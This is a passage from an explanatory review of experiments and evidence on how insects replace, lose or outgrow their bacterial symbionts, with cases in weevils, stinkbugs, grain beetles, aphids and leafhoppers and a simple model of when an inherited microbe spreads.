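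The team followed the descendants of one infected pair. All ten weevils tested in the next generation had inherited the bacterium, but only half of the 20 tested in the generation after that had it. The team then bred only from weevils that glowed. With this selection, the infection lasted for ten generations, and about half of the weevils in each generation inherited it.

The native symbiont was hard to displace. When the team injected the new bacterium into eggs that still had *S. pierantonius*, on average only 19 per cent of the next generation inherited it, and five of nine family lines did not pass it on at all. Weevils in the same laboratory population almost always inherit the native bacterium. The two bacteria could live together in the same host cells, so the new one met the first condition for a replacement, colonising the host. It did not come close to meeting the third, the loss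 of the old symbiont.

At first the introduced bacterium also used up tyrosine instead of supplying it. Weevils that carried it had redder, less hardened shells than weevils with no symbiont. Su and colleagues then deleted *tyrR*, a gene whose protein limits the bacterium's production of tyrosine and a related amino acid, phenylalanine. The altered bacterium overproduced both and released some of them.

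Weevils with the tyrosine-releasing strain had shells about as dark as those of weevils without a symbiont, but their larvae developed faster (p < 0.001), a net benefit. Weevils with their native symbiont had darker shells than either group and developed fastest. The team measured inheritance over ten generations with the glowing strain instead, so no single line of weevils showed both inheritance and the benefit.

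Deleting any one of five genes made the bacterium release these amino acids. Su and colleagues argue that releasing a nutrient is not a major obstacle to a new partnership, because mutations often break genes in nature. A single deletion can also work against a partnership. The bacteria use a chemical signal to limit the activity of their toxin genes. When the team injected 55 eggs with a strain that could not make this signal, only one larva emerged, and it was uninfected.

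### Stinkbugs: survival improves faster than fertility

The brown-winged green stinkbug, *Plautia stali*, keeps its symbiont in pouches of the gut, outside its cells, so researchers can replace the bacterium without injections. Mothers smear the symbiont, *Pantoea*, onto their eggs, and the hatchlings suck it up from the shells. If researchers sterilise the eggs, the young get no bacteria and all die before adulthood, whereas more than 70 per cent of those with *Pantoea* become adults.

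In *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist* (2022), Koga, Moriyama and colleagues fed *E. coli* to newborn stinkbugs from sterilised eggs, in place of their usual symbiont, *Pantoea*. Between 5 and 10 per cent became adults, most of them small and dark. *E. coli* had settled in the gut pouches where *Pantoea* normally lives, and some mothers passed it on, though less reliably than *Pantoea*.

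The team then tried to evolve a better partner, starting with a strain of *E. coli* that mutates roughly a hundred times faster than normal. In each generation they chose one female from each line, either the first to mature or the greenest, since healthy adults are green. They ground up her symbiotic organ and fed it to newborns that had no bacteria. These newborns always came from the same inbred stock, so only the *E. coli* could evolve.

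In two of the 19 fast-mutating lines, insect survival rose sharply and stayed high, starting in the second generation in one line and the seventh in the other. In the 18 lines with a normal mutation rate, survival stayed poor almost throughout. Both improved lines had a mutation in the control system that switches *E. coli* to other foods when glucose runs out. One mutation disabled the gene *cyaA*, and the other altered the gene *crp*. When the researchers put either mutation alone into ordinary *E. coli*, about as many insects survived as with the evolved lines.

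Disrupting a gene that limits methionine production is another single change that makes *Escherichia coli* a useful partner for the stinkbug (Wang, Koga and colleagues, 2026, *Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug*). *Reconstructing the Early Evolution of Insect-Bacterial Mutualism*, a review by Koga and Wang, adds a mutation that makes tryptophan accumulate, but combining the methionine and tryptophan changes did not bring a proportionally larger benefit. The review also reports that some soil bacteria can support the stinkbug's normal development without any laboratory evolution, so a possible replacement may already be living near the insect.

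The native *Pantoea* still has all the genes of the control system that the *E. coli* mutations disrupted, so it must have become a good partner by another route. It is also much better for the stinkbug's fertility, as *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* shows:

| Bacterium fed to newborns | Share that became adults | Eggs in the first 30 days of adult life |
|---|---|---|
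| Native *Pantoea* | 71.7% | About 300 |
| Evolved *E. coli* | 56.5% | Fewer than 100 |
| *E. coli* with only *cyaA* disabled | 56.0% | Fewer than 100 |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | 3.9% | Fewer than 100 |

The researchers had selected for fast growth or green colour, never for the number of eggs, and egg numbers hardly improved.

When newborn insects drank a roughly equal mixture of the evolved *E. coli* and the native *Pantoea*, the *E. coli* took over in most of them. The strain with only *cyaA* disabled was ahead of *Pantoea* in young insects but had fallen behind by adulthood, so other mutations in the evolved strain must have helped it compete.

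*Pantoea* may have lost because it is inherited. Stinkbug mothers pass it to their young with few rivals present, so natural selection may have done little to keep it competitive. Other stinkbugs pick up their symbionts from soil in every generation, and in those species the native strains usually win. Mixing the two bacteria equally also favoured *E. coli*, because *Pantoea* would greatly outnumber any stray *E. coli* on a real eggshell.

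### Grain beetles: the old partner disappears

The clearest case of a newcomer destroying an established partnership inside an insect's cells comes from Krüsemer and colleagues, who worked with the saw-toothed grain beetle, *Oryzaephilus surinamensis*. The beetle's ancient symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans silvanidophilus*, makes prephenate, which the beetle turns into tyrosine for its shell. The symbiont's genome is only about 308,000 DNA letters long. *Inhibition of a nutritional endosymbiont by glyphosate abolishes mutualistic benefit* reports that the symbiont's main benefit is protecting the beetle from drying out. This protection matters in places such as dry grain stores.

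The introduced bacterium was again *Sodalis praecaptivus* with the red fluorescent protein, but without the deletion that makes it release tyrosine. The researchers cut off the rear third of each female's wing cases and injected about 6,000 bacteria into her abdomen. Control females received salt water. A week later, all 297 surviving females in the *Sodalis* group glowed red, and none of the 305 surviving controls did. By then an infected beetle carried roughly 15 million copies of a *Sodalis* gene, which indicates how much the bacteria had multiplied.

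*Sodalis* spread through the blood, fat tissue, nerve cord and ovaries, and entered the bacteriomes, where *Shikimatogenerans* lives. Bacteria injected into adult grain beetles reached the developing eggs, which did not happen in the maize weevil. When the team paired infected females with uninfected males, 93.75 per cent of the young inherited *Sodalis*. Infected males did not pass it to their young or their mates. *Sodalis* therefore met the first two conditions, colonising the host and passing efficiently to its offspring.

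#### How the old symbiont was lost

In the first generation of offspring, beetles infected with *Sodalis* had about as many copies of *Shikimatogenerans* DNA as uninfected ones (p = 0.19), so the old symbiont did not decline steadily. But where it shared a host cell with *Sodalis*, its cells were swollen, misshapen and at least 30 per cent longer than normal. In neighbouring host cells with almost no *Sodalis*, *Shikimatogenerans* looked normal.

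The team examined 12 infected offspring for the old symbiont, and two had neither the symbiont nor visible bacteriomes. By the third generation, only six infected beetles survived, five adults and a pupa, and all six had lost the old symbiont. Ten control beetles from the third and later generations still had it. If infection made no difference, this split would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

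That calculation treats the beetles as independent. The team had moved the spare first-generation beetles into shared boxes to breed, so the six survivors could have been close relatives. If a common ancestor had lost *Shikimatogenerans*, all six would lack it because of that one loss. Six is also a small sample. If only 60 per cent of infected beetles had lost the old symbiont, six unrelated beetles would all lack it about one time in 20. The result is good evidence that *Sodalis* can cause the loss, but weak evidence that it always does so within three generations.

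#### Why the old symbiont may have failed

The team measured gene activity in the bacteriomes to see how each partner reacted. In the injected beetles, the activity of 150 of the insect's own genes had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. In their offspring, 46 genes had changed this much. The largest changes were in immune genes, including genes for proteins that kill bacteria, but *Sodalis* survived this response.

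None of the 276 *Shikimatogenerans* genes in the analysis changed that much. The largest increase, to about 1.7 times the normal level, was in a gene for breaking down the amino acid proline, and 13 other genes changed less. The *Shikimatogenerans* genome has no protein-coding genes predicted to regulate other genes. Krüsemer and colleagues conclude that the ancient symbiont could not adjust to the intruder, though they note that bacteria have other ways of controlling their genes.

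An inability to respond would help explain why *Shikimatogenerans* was vulnerable, but not what killed it. The researchers suspect that it competed with *Sodalis* for food. The beetle has to supply *Shikimatogenerans* with almost everything it needs, so the bacteriomes are probably rich in nutrients that *Sodalis* can use. The increase in the proline gene fits a shortage of amino acids. The beetle's immune attack on *Sodalis* may also have harmed the old symbiont, which has no protective cell wall. The experiment did not distinguish between these possible causes, or establish whether *Shikimatogenerans* died in the bacteriomes or failed to reach the eggs.

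In the maize weevil, the same newcomer did badly against the native symbiont, *S. pierantonius*, a recent arrival with a genome about 15 times as large as that of *Shikimatogenerans*. The difference in outcome is consistent with the idea that genome erosion makes a symbiont easier to displace. But the two insects also differ in their immune systems and ovaries, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered.

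#### What it cost the beetles

About 80 per cent of the control beetles lived through the 80 days of observation, but almost none of the infected beetles did. More than half of the infected beetles were dead by day 50. Infected females produced significantly fewer larvae, and their offspring had paler shells of normal thickness. The beetles had increased the activity of a gene for turning phenylalanine into tyrosine, another sign that *Sodalis* was using up tyrosine.

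*Sodalis* therefore did not meet the fourth condition. It gave no net benefit and did not take over the old symbiont's role. The researchers think it could evolve to do so, because it passes only from mother to young. Their experiment could not test this, because they killed the last infected beetles to examine them. The Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology's *Millions-of-years-old insect symbioses are surprisingly fragile* (2026) mentions plans for larger studies of how infection affects the beetles and their offspring.

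### Would the newcomer spread?

The spread of *Sodalis* through a beetle population would depend on how many offspring infected females leave and what share of those offspring inherit it. An inheritance rate of 93.75 per cent seems high enough.

Suppose that a share *p* of females carries a bacterium that passes only from mothers. For every daughter that an uninfected female leaves, a carrier leaves *w* daughters, counting only those that survive to breed. A share *t* of the carriers' daughters inherits the bacterium. In the next generation, the share of females that carry it is:

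*pwt* / (1 − *p* + *pw*)

The numerator is the number of daughters that inherit the bacterium, and the denominator is the number of all daughters. When carriers are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the share of carriers is multiplied by *w* × *t* in each generation. A rare newcomer therefore increases only if *w* × *t* is greater than 1.

With *t* at 0.9375, *w* must be greater than 1/0.9375, or about 1.07. Infected beetles would have to leave about 7 per cent more breeding daughters than uninfected ones to make up for the daughters that do not inherit *Sodalis*. The infected beetles in the experiment produced fewer larvae and died sooner, so they were well below this threshold. If *w* were 0.5, an invented value, the share of carriers would fall from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent in three generations. *Sodalis* persisted in the laboratory because the researchers bred infected males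 with infected females.

The requirement is harder to meet in the weevils. Only half the offspring inherited the bacterium, so carriers would have to leave more than twice as many daughters as other females for it to spread. If they left the same number, the infected share would halve each generation, and after ten generations only about one weevil in a thousand would carry it. Among weevils that kept their native symbiont, 19 per cent of offspring inherited the newcomer, so carriers would need more than five times as many daughters.

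For the stinkbugs, the survival and egg counts give a rough value of *w*. A newborn with the evolved *E. coli* has a 56.5 per cent chance of becoming an adult and, if it does, lays fewer than 100 eggs in 30 days. One with *Pantoea* has a 71.7 per cent chance and lays about 300. Multiplying survival by eggs gives fewer than 57 eggs per newborn compared with about 215, so *w* is below about 0.27. Even if every mother carrying the evolved *E. coli* passed it on, the bacterium would become rarer unless it also spread to insects whose mothers lacked it.

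Some symbionts spread from one insect to another as well as from mother to offspring. *A rapidly spreading deleterious aphid endosymbiont* describes how researchers transferred the bacterium *Rickettsiella viridis* into green peach aphids. The bacterium greatly reduced the number of young they had, yet at 19 °C it spread rapidly through caged populations because aphids also caught it from one another through the plants they fed on. It did not spread at 25 °C. The rule *w* × *t* > 1 applies only when mothers are the sole source of infection, as they seem to be for *Sodalis* in grain beetles.

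A newcomer above the threshold may still fail to reach every insect. With *t* at 0.9375 and *w* at 1.2, the share of carriers would level off at 62.5 per cent, because one in 16 of each carrier's daughters would start a new uninfected line. If the newcomer had already eliminated a symbiont the insect could not live without, those daughters would have no partner and leave no descendants. The newcomer could then spread to the whole population, so an insect's dependence on microbes can help a beneficial newcomer complete a replacement.

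### From the laboratory to nature

Each experiment met a different part of the four conditions:

| Experiment | Newcomer colonised the host | Passed to offspring | Old symbiont disappeared | Net benefit, with the old role taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Serratia* in pea aphids | Yes | Yes | Only because researchers removed it | Partly |
| New *Buchnera* strain in pea aphids | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the help of heat | Yes, but the newcomer was the same kind of microbe |
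| *Sodalis* in maize weevils | Yes | To about half | Only because researchers removed it | Partly, after engineering |
| Evolved *E. coli* in stinkbugs | Yes | Unreliably | In most insects given both bacteria | Partly, and much less than the native symbiont |
| *Sodalis* in grain beetles | Yes | To 93.75% | Yes, in all six third-generation beetles examined | No |

The grain beetle experiment most changes the usual account of replacement, in which the old partner decays or the newcomer first becomes useful. In the experiment, a harmful newcomer eliminated a working partner before providing any benefit. Krüsemer and colleagues write that earlier studies had not described a new microbe causing such a loss. Their result shows that this order of events is possible, but not that any of the replacements inferred from family trees happened that way.

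The choice of insect matters because this beetle can manage without its symbiont in the laboratory. The beetles lived on oat flakes at 27–28 °C and 60 per cent humidity, away from predators. Losing the old symbiont would probably have harmed them more in a dry grain store, so the experiment may understate the harm.

Injection also put thousands of bacteria past the beetle's shell and gut in a single step, and the experiment does not show how often bacteria get past these barriers in nature. Su and colleagues suggest that weevil larvae might pick up bacteria through wounds, and parasitic wasps can carry symbionts from one aphid to another. A natural infection might start with far fewer bacteria, which the insect's immune system might then clear.

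The experiments may also understate what is possible because they covered so few generations. The stinkbug study took almost two years to cover about a dozen, and the infected grain beetles lasted for three. A natural population could host thousands of failed infections before one produced a bacterium that was both mild and useful. *Sodalis*'s failure to meet the fourth condition in three generations is therefore little evidence that it never could.

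The experiments are least informative about insects that cannot do without their symbiont. A newcomer that eliminated *Buchnera* before it could feed the aphids would die out with them. The pea aphids in the 2003 experiment did not die out when researchers removed *Buchnera*, because *Serratia* could already do part of *Buchnera*'s work.

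## Does the insect become independent or only change supplier?

Replacement usually frees an insect from one microbe but leaves it in need of another. Grain weevils, for example, still depend on a microbe for tyrosine. A few insect groups, however, no longer seem to need any microbe for nutrition.

### The same nutrients from a different microbe

In the replacements below, the newcomer seems to supply much the same nutrients as the old partner did, though the evidence varies in strength.

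| Insects | Old partner | New partner | What the insect still needs | Evidence that the newcomer supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain weevils | *Nardonella* | *Sodalis pierantonius* | Tyrosine | Weevils without *Sodalis* have thin, pale shells |
| Some cicadas | *Hodgkinia* | Fungi | Histidine, methionine, vitamins | Genes in one fungal genome |
| *Geopemphigus* aphids | *Buchnera* | *Skilesia* | Essential amino acids, vitamins | Genes in the newcomer's genome |
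| Some leafhoppers | *Nasuia* | Fungi | Probably two essential amino acids | The fungi occur where *Nasuia* is missing, and they enter the eggs |

*Extremely distinct microbial communities in closely related leafhopper subfamilies* (Kobiałka, Świerczewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in southern Poland of 18 leafhopper species that drink phloem sap. All 66 insects examined carried the ancient symbiont *Sulcia*. Three genera lacked its usual companion, *Nasuia*, and all three had a fungus in the fat body instead. Other leafhoppers have lost both *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*. According to *The Gut Microbiota of the Insect Infraorder Pentatomomorpha*, the bacterium *Cardinium*, a yeast-like fungus or both fill the nutritional role in these insects.

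Part of this pattern follows from the definition of replacement, which requires the new microbe to take over the old one's role. The table would therefore leave out an insect that lost both its microbe and its need for one, or an insect that took in a useless microbe and died out. It can show what successful replacements are like, but not how often insects stop needing a microbe.

The same thing can happen with a need other than food. Beetles of the subfamily Lagriinae carry *Burkholderia* bacteria that make lagriamide, which protects the beetles' eggs and larvae from fungi. *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles* adds 11 genomes of these bacteria, from seven beetle species in five countries. The bacteria's family tree did not match the beetles', and the best explanation was that beetles had acquired the bacteria at least four separate times,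 each time taking in one with the same cluster of genes for lagriamide.

An insect's needs can also change when it changes partners. Krüsemer and colleagues note that a new symbiont may add benefits the old one never provided. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* mentions the hypothesis that some very old replacements, including the arrival of *Hodgkinia* in cicadas, accompanied new nutritional needs as the insects' diets diversified.

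### What becomes of the newcomer

A newcomer that passes from mother to offspring faces the same conditions that eroded the old symbiont, including Muller's ratchet. The aphid symbiont *Serratia symbiotica* shows where this can lead, because different aphids carry it in different states of decay. Gil and Latorre compare its strains with *Serratia marcescens*, a free-living relative:

| *Serratia* strain | Aphid's dependence on it | Genome size (million DNA letters) |
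|---|---|---|
| Free-living *S. marcescens* | None | 5.11 |
| From the black bean aphid | Can live without it | 3.58 |
| From the pea aphid | Can live without it | 2.57 |
| From the cedar aphid | Needs it | 1.76 |
| From the giant willow aphid | Needs it | 0.65 |

The strain from the black bean aphid can still grow on its own in the laboratory. The table compares separate lineages, not one lineage over time, so it shows a likely direction of change but not its speed. In the Lagriinae beetles, too, the symbiont's genome eroded after each acquisition.

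A microbe can lose its independence well before its genome shrinks. *Weevil Carbohydrate Intake Triggers Endosymbiont Proliferation* points out that *Sodalis pierantonius* can no longer thrive outside the weevil's bacteriocytes, though its genome is still large. Gene activity may change even earlier. When Krüsemer and colleagues injected *Sodalis praecaptivus* into grain beetles, 20 of the bacterium's 100 most active genes were for swimming. These genes were much less active in the beetles' offspring, which had inherited the bacteria. Relaxed selection may then let such little-used genes decay.

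The host also restrains the newcomer. *Endosymbiont-containing germarium transcriptional survey in a cereal weevil* explains that keeping a bacterium with active invasion genes, such as *Sodalis pierantonius*, inside bacteriocytes prevents it from constantly provoking the weevil's immune system. The review *What can a weevil teach a fly, and reciprocally* discusses coleoptericin A as one control. The weevil makes this small antibacterial protein in its bacteriocytes, where it stops *Sodalis* cells from dividing, so they grow into long threads. When researchers suppressed the weevil's gene for the protein, the bacteria spread into other tissues.

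A second protein, PGRP-LB, protects the bacteria from the weevil's immune system, which would otherwise eliminate them. It cuts pieces of their cell wall into fragments that do not set off an immune attack. The number of bacteria a weevil carries also depends on the insect's own genes, as researchers found when they crossed fast-developing weevils with slow-developing ones.

### Ten years of decay in a laboratory culture

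Most evidence for genome erosion comes from comparing living species, because researchers cannot grow most old symbionts outside their hosts. They can grow *Sodalis glossinidius*, a bacterium from tsetse flies. It is a facultative symbiont, and the share of flies carrying it ranges from 0 to 94 per cent across wild populations. About 49 per cent of its genes are broken, compared with about 1 per cent in free-living bacteria, so it seems to be partway through the change to life inside a host.

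*Laboratory evolution drives continued genome degradation in the facultative tsetse symbiont* (Pescod, Haines and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept this bacterium outside the fly for ten years. In 2007 the laboratory isolated one strain from each of two male flies in the same colony and froze both. Researchers sequenced the first strain, B4, after growing it only once. From 2009 they grew the second, C1, at 27 °C and moved it to fresh food every 10 to 14 days, alternating between plates of sheep's blood and a liquid made for insect cells. After about 300 transfers they sequenced C1 and compared it with B4.

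The two genomes were 99.99 per cent identical, but C1 lacked a stretch of 16,493 DNA letters, about 0.4 per cent of its genome. The stretch had contained 13 apparently working genes and 18 that were already broken. Elsewhere on the chromosome, the researchers found 39 small insertions, 8 small deletions and about ten single-letter changes. Of the 32 insertions inside genes, 12 shifted how the cell reads the gene, which usually ruins the protein.

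One of the missing genes, *thiM*, helps the bacterium make thiamin. Tsetse flies need this vitamin but cannot make it, and blood contains too little. *Sodalis* had kept *thiM* in the fly even after losing other genes for making thiamin, then lost it in a culture medium that contained the vitamin. This fits the idea that selection had preserved the gene because it was useful in the fly. But with only one evolved line, Pescod and colleagues could not tell whether the loss was an adaptation or an accident. Many of the other missing genes help move sugars and sulphur compounds into the cell.

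Some of the differences between B4 and C1 may have existed in the two flies before the experiment began, because B4 is a sister strain of C1, not its ancestor. Sequencing the frozen 2007 sample of C1 would settle this. The two genomes were also sequenced on different machines, so some of the smallest differences could be sequencing errors.

The experiment probably covered fewer generations than the paper's estimate of about 10,000. That many would require the bacteria to divide every nine hours for ten years without a pause. If each transfer diluted them a thousandfold, they would have doubled about ten times between transfers, for a total of about 3,000 generations. The bacteria also lived in a dish, with plenty of food and no host to serve. In a fly, selection would have removed some of these mutations. The study is therefore good evidence that a partly eroded genome can keep losing genes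 within a decade, but a poor guide to how fast a new symbiont's genome decays inside an insect.

### Leafhoppers that stopped needing a symbiont

The clearest case of insects that stopped needing an obligate symbiont is the Typhlocybinae, a subfamily closely related to the sap-feeding leafhoppers. These small leafhoppers pierce leaf cells and suck out the contents, which are much more nutritious than sap. In the same Polish survey, Kobiałka's team sequenced the microbes of 24 Typhlocybinae species and examined three individuals of each under the microscope. None of the species had an obligate symbiont or a bacteriome, and the team saw no microbes entering the eggs.

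The ancestors of these insects almost certainly had such a partner. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* dates the partnership with *Sulcia* to roughly 300 million years ago, long before the two subfamilies separated. Most of their relatives still have *Sulcia*.

Some species from the two subfamilies live on the same kind of tree, which makes the comparison more convincing. On hornbeam, *Oncopsis carpini* drinks sap and carries the symbionts *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*, while *Fagocyba cruenta* eats cell contents and has neither. White willow has a similar pair. The difference seems to depend on which part of the leaf the insect feeds from rather than on the species of tree.

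The 24 species can't be counted as 24 independent losses, because they may all have inherited the loss from one ancestor. But the team's family tree of the insects places most of the sap-feeders on a branch inside the Typhlocybinae. If that were right, the cell-feeders would have lost their symbionts more than once, because a lineage without *Sulcia* could hardly get it back. The tree is based on a single mitochondrial gene, though, which is weak evidence for such old branches.

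These leafhoppers do carry other bacteria. *Wolbachia*, which often manipulates its host's reproduction and sometimes makes B vitamins, was present in 21 of the 24 species. Because the other three lack it, it is unlikely to be a substitute for *Sulcia* across the whole group. Kobiałka and colleagues did not remove the remaining bacteria to see how the insects would fare, but they call for experiments of this kind.

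The order of events is also uncertain. A sap-feeder that suddenly lost its symbionts would die, so the researchers assume that the insects gradually changed their diet and lost their partners over the same period. They suggest that competition with larger leafhoppers, or difficulty piercing deep enough to reach the sap, might have started the change. Despite the loss, Typhlocybinae is the second-largest subfamily of leafhoppers, and its members feed on a wider range of plants than the sap-feeders in the survey.

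A better diet may not be enough to make every insect independent of its symbiont. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) describes symbionts that become part of a host's basic processes and so create a need the host didn't have before. Aphids may have acquired such a need, since those without *Buchnera* have few or no young even when their food has enough nutrients. To become independent, an aphid would have to be able to reproduce normally without *Buchnera* as well as find richer food.

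### Genes acquired from other bacteria

An insect might also stop needing a symbiont by acquiring the microbe's genes. Krüsemer and colleagues point out that keeping a symbiont burdens the insect, so an insect that could do the chemistry itself might benefit from losing its partner. In psyllids and whiteflies, however, the insect's genes have taken over only some of the chemistry, and the symbiont has stayed.

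In psyllids, the symbiont *Carsonella* still has a gene for making the amino acid phenylalanine, but the gene has lost the section for a necessary enzyme, chorismate mutase. The insects have a gene for this enzyme in their own DNA, acquired from a different bacterium. *Carsonella* also has a damaged gene for an enzyme needed to make arginine, and the psyllids have a bacterial gene that makes a working version. *Chromosome-Level Assemblies of Three Candidatus Liberibacter solanacearum Vectors* reports both genes in three more psyllid species. In whiteflies, *Metabolic Coevolution in the Bacterial Symbiosis of Whiteflies* describes several insect genes that make up for amino acid genes the symbiont *Portiera* has lost.

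Acquiring a few genes in this way can make the partners more dependent on each other. Neither the psyllid nor *Carsonella* can make phenylalanine alone. To live without the symbiont, the insect would need a working gene for every step that only the symbiont can carry out in making the nutrients it supplies. An insect that relied on its symbiont only for tyrosine would have to acquire far fewer genes than one that gets most of its essential amino acids from a microbe.

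An insect that no longer needs a symbiont is more independent than one that has replaced its symbiont, because it also escapes the cycle of decay. The grain weevil's new partner is already losing genes and may one day have to be replaced too, whereas a leafhopper that feeds on the contents of plant cells has no such partner to lose. But independence gained through a change of diet may last only as long as the new diet, since some scale insects seem to have acquired new symbionts after returning to sap.

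### Grain weevils digest their bacteria

Grain weevils need their symbiont mainly while they grow and build their adult shell. In the 1930s an Egyptian scientist noticed that the symbiont organs on an adult weevil's gut disappear soon after it matures. *Insects Recycle Endosymbionts when the Benefit Is Over* (Vigneron, Masson and colleagues, 2014) explains what happens to these organs.

The gut bacteria multiply rapidly during the first week of adult life, when the weevil needs large amounts of tyrosine and phenylalanine for its shell. The increase is fourfold according to Yong's report on the study (*Lessons from Nature*, 2014) and more than tenfold according to the review of weevils and tsetse flies. The weevil then digests the bacteria. Its cells enclose them, break them down and reuse the material, a process called autophagy, and afterwards the bacteriocytes destroy themselves. Within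 about two weeks the gut bacteria are gone, though the adult can live for six months. Because the process is orderly, pieces of dead bacteria do not leak out and set off an immune reaction.

Vigneron's team suspected that the signal was DOPA, which the weevil makes from tyrosine to harden its shell. When they fed DOPA to weevils, the bacteria disappeared two days early. But in the 2023 study of grain weevils, DOPA rose while the bacteria were disappearing, not beforehand, which casts doubt on this explanation. Extra DOPA may speed up the process even if something else normally starts it.

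The 2023 study also suggests why a weevil might gain from getting rid of its bacteria. When researchers withheld food from young adults for two extra days, more of those with bacteria died, while those without bacteria survived as well as before. The bacteria may have been using energy the hungry insects could not spare. On a diet of pure starch, however, weevils with bacteria did better. All those without bacteria died, while those with bacteria kept a small population in the gut for about ten days longer than usual. An adult therefore still needs reasonable food to live independently of the bacteria.

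The weevil lineage does not become independent either. A separate population of *Sodalis* in the female's ovaries escapes digestion and passes into the eggs. Each new weevil needs those bacteria to grow quickly and build a dark, hard shell.

### The fate of the displaced microbe

When a cicada lineage replaces *Hodgkinia* with a fungus, the cicadas survive but their *Hodgkinia* dies out. The insect needs histidine and methionine, which many microbes can make. *Hodgkinia* can live only in a cicada's cells, because it has lost the genes for living anywhere else. The grain beetle's old symbiont is similarly dependent, because it cannot make its own vitamins, fatty acids or DNA components.

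The microbe dies out only in the lineage that replaced it. *Nardonella* survives in palm weevils, *Hodgkinia* in many cicadas and *Buchnera* in almost all aphids. The insect has the advantage only if a substitute is available, because without one, an insect as dependent as an aphid dies out along with its microbe.

The imbalance also develops over time. The fungus in the cicada *Meimuna opalifera* and the *Serratia* in black bean aphids can still grow alone, and *Sodalis glossinidius* has lived in a dish for a decade. These microbes might survive elsewhere if their hosts replaced them, but a symbiont with a few hundred genes could not.

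### Does the microbe benefit?

Biologists often call these partnerships mutualisms, meaning that both sides benefit. *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual* (Keeling and McCutcheon, 2017) argues that a long and stable partnership is not evidence that both do. The host may be exploiting a microbe that can no longer leave.

Researchers can measure what an aphid gains from *Buchnera* by removing the bacterium, but they can't measure what *Buchnera* gains by taking it out of the aphid. It dies outside the aphid, which shows that it depends on the aphid now. It would die there even if its ancestors would have done better by never entering an aphid, so its death doesn't show that it gained from the partnership.

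A clearer example is *Euplotes*, a single-celled pond organism that cannot survive without a bacterium called *Polynucleobacter*, which also has free-living relatives. The University of British Columbia's *Hostage situation or harmony* (2017) reports that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in fresh bacteria from the water and later discards them. The researchers say the bacteria gain nothing from this. "They're being replaced, just like you change your clothes," said Keeling, who took part in the work. Insects with inherited symbionts change partners far less often.

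Inheritance is the main reason to expect insects and their symbionts to share more interests. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, argue that new symbionts tend to be parasites, but that being passed from mother to offspring favours a shift towards mutual benefit. The grain weevil's bacteria fit this view, even though those in the gut die. The gut bacteria are close relatives of those in the ovaries, so by helping to build a strong weevil they help their relatives reach the next generation. Yong compares them to worker ants, which have no young but help the queen reproduce.

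Even inherited symbionts compete within one host, which can harm the insect. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model partners that cannot live apart and find that selection usually favours symbionts that exploit their host. This is most likely when each host cell holds many symbionts, when they mutate or multiply quickly, or when they can move between hosts. The host evolves to extract resources in return, and the result is often a stalemate. *Buchnera* meets the first condition, since each bacteriocyte holds thousands of its cells, but it hardly ever moves between aphid lineages.

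## How often do old partnerships end, and what can we not see?

Nobody has measured how often insects in general replace a partner they need. Some blood-feeding flies have replaced their bacterial partners several times, while almost all aphids still have *Buchnera*. Such cases are hard to turn into odds because most insects that lost a vital partner and found no substitute have left no descendants to study.

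### Counting changes instead of species

Fifteen Japanese cicada species carry a fungus in place of *Hodgkinia*, but as few as three replacements could explain them. A single replacement can leave 50 species with the fungus if the ancestor's descendants later split into that many, or just one if they never split. The number of species with a new partner therefore depends heavily on how fast the insects split into new species afterwards.

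A better measure is the number of changes divided by the time in which they could have happened, which is the total length of all the branches in a dated family tree. If a group's branches add up to 2,000 million years and the tree requires four changes, the rate is one change per 500 million years of lineage time.

Aphids allow a rough estimate of how often old partnerships end. There are around 4,000 species, and their partnership with *Buchnera* is at least 150 million years old, according to Liang, Dikow and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts*. If aphids multiplied steadily from two lineages to 4,000 over that time, the branches leading to living species would add up to about 79,000 million years. Two complete losses of *Buchnera* are known, which gives a rate of about one per 40,000 million years. At that rate, a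 lineage followed for 100 million years would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of replacing *Buchnera*.

This figure is probably too low, because researchers have checked only a fraction of aphid species. If the true number of losses were 20, the chance would be about 1 in 40. The rate also depends on the age of the partnership, which published estimates put at 80 to 280 million years. With two losses, that range gives a rate between one per 21,000 million years and one per 74,000 million years.

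### Frequent change in some insects, long stability in others

Louse flies, relatives of tsetse flies, live on the blood of birds and mammals. In *Arsenophonus and Sodalis replacements shape evolution of symbiosis in louse flies*, Šochová, Husník and colleagues (2017) collected louse flies in seven countries and looked for bacteria whose family trees matched the flies' and whose DNA showed signs of long confinement in a host. They found at least four separate lineages of *Arsenophonus* that the flies probably need, and one of *Sodalis*. In the fly genus *Crataerina*, a newer *Arsenophonus*, whose genome was still shrinking, had recently replaced the older one.

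If the common ancestor of louse flies already needed a symbiont, at most one of those five lineages can descend from that original symbiont. The other four would be replacements, and the change in *Crataerina* would be a fifth. But the flies' family tree is poorly resolved and the team did not date it, so nobody can yet calculate a rate of replacement.

One of these flies, the sheep ked (*Melophagus ovinus*), depends on an *Arsenophonus* but can also carry a possible next replacement, a *Sodalis* that has all the same pathways for making B vitamins, plus one for thiamin. This *Sodalis* lives in the bacteriome and in the milk glands that feed the larvae, which gives it a route to the next generation.

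Feather lice have also taken in new bacteria many times. Soto-Patiño, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and repeated acquisition of Sodalis endosymbiotic bacteria*, searched the DNA of 1,020 lice from 140 genera and found *Sodalis* in 228 of them, from 57 genera. The bacteria's evolutionary tree mostly did not match the lice's, and closely related lice sometimes had distantly related *Sodalis*. The search did not establish what partner, if any, each louse lineage had before it acquired *Sodalis*.

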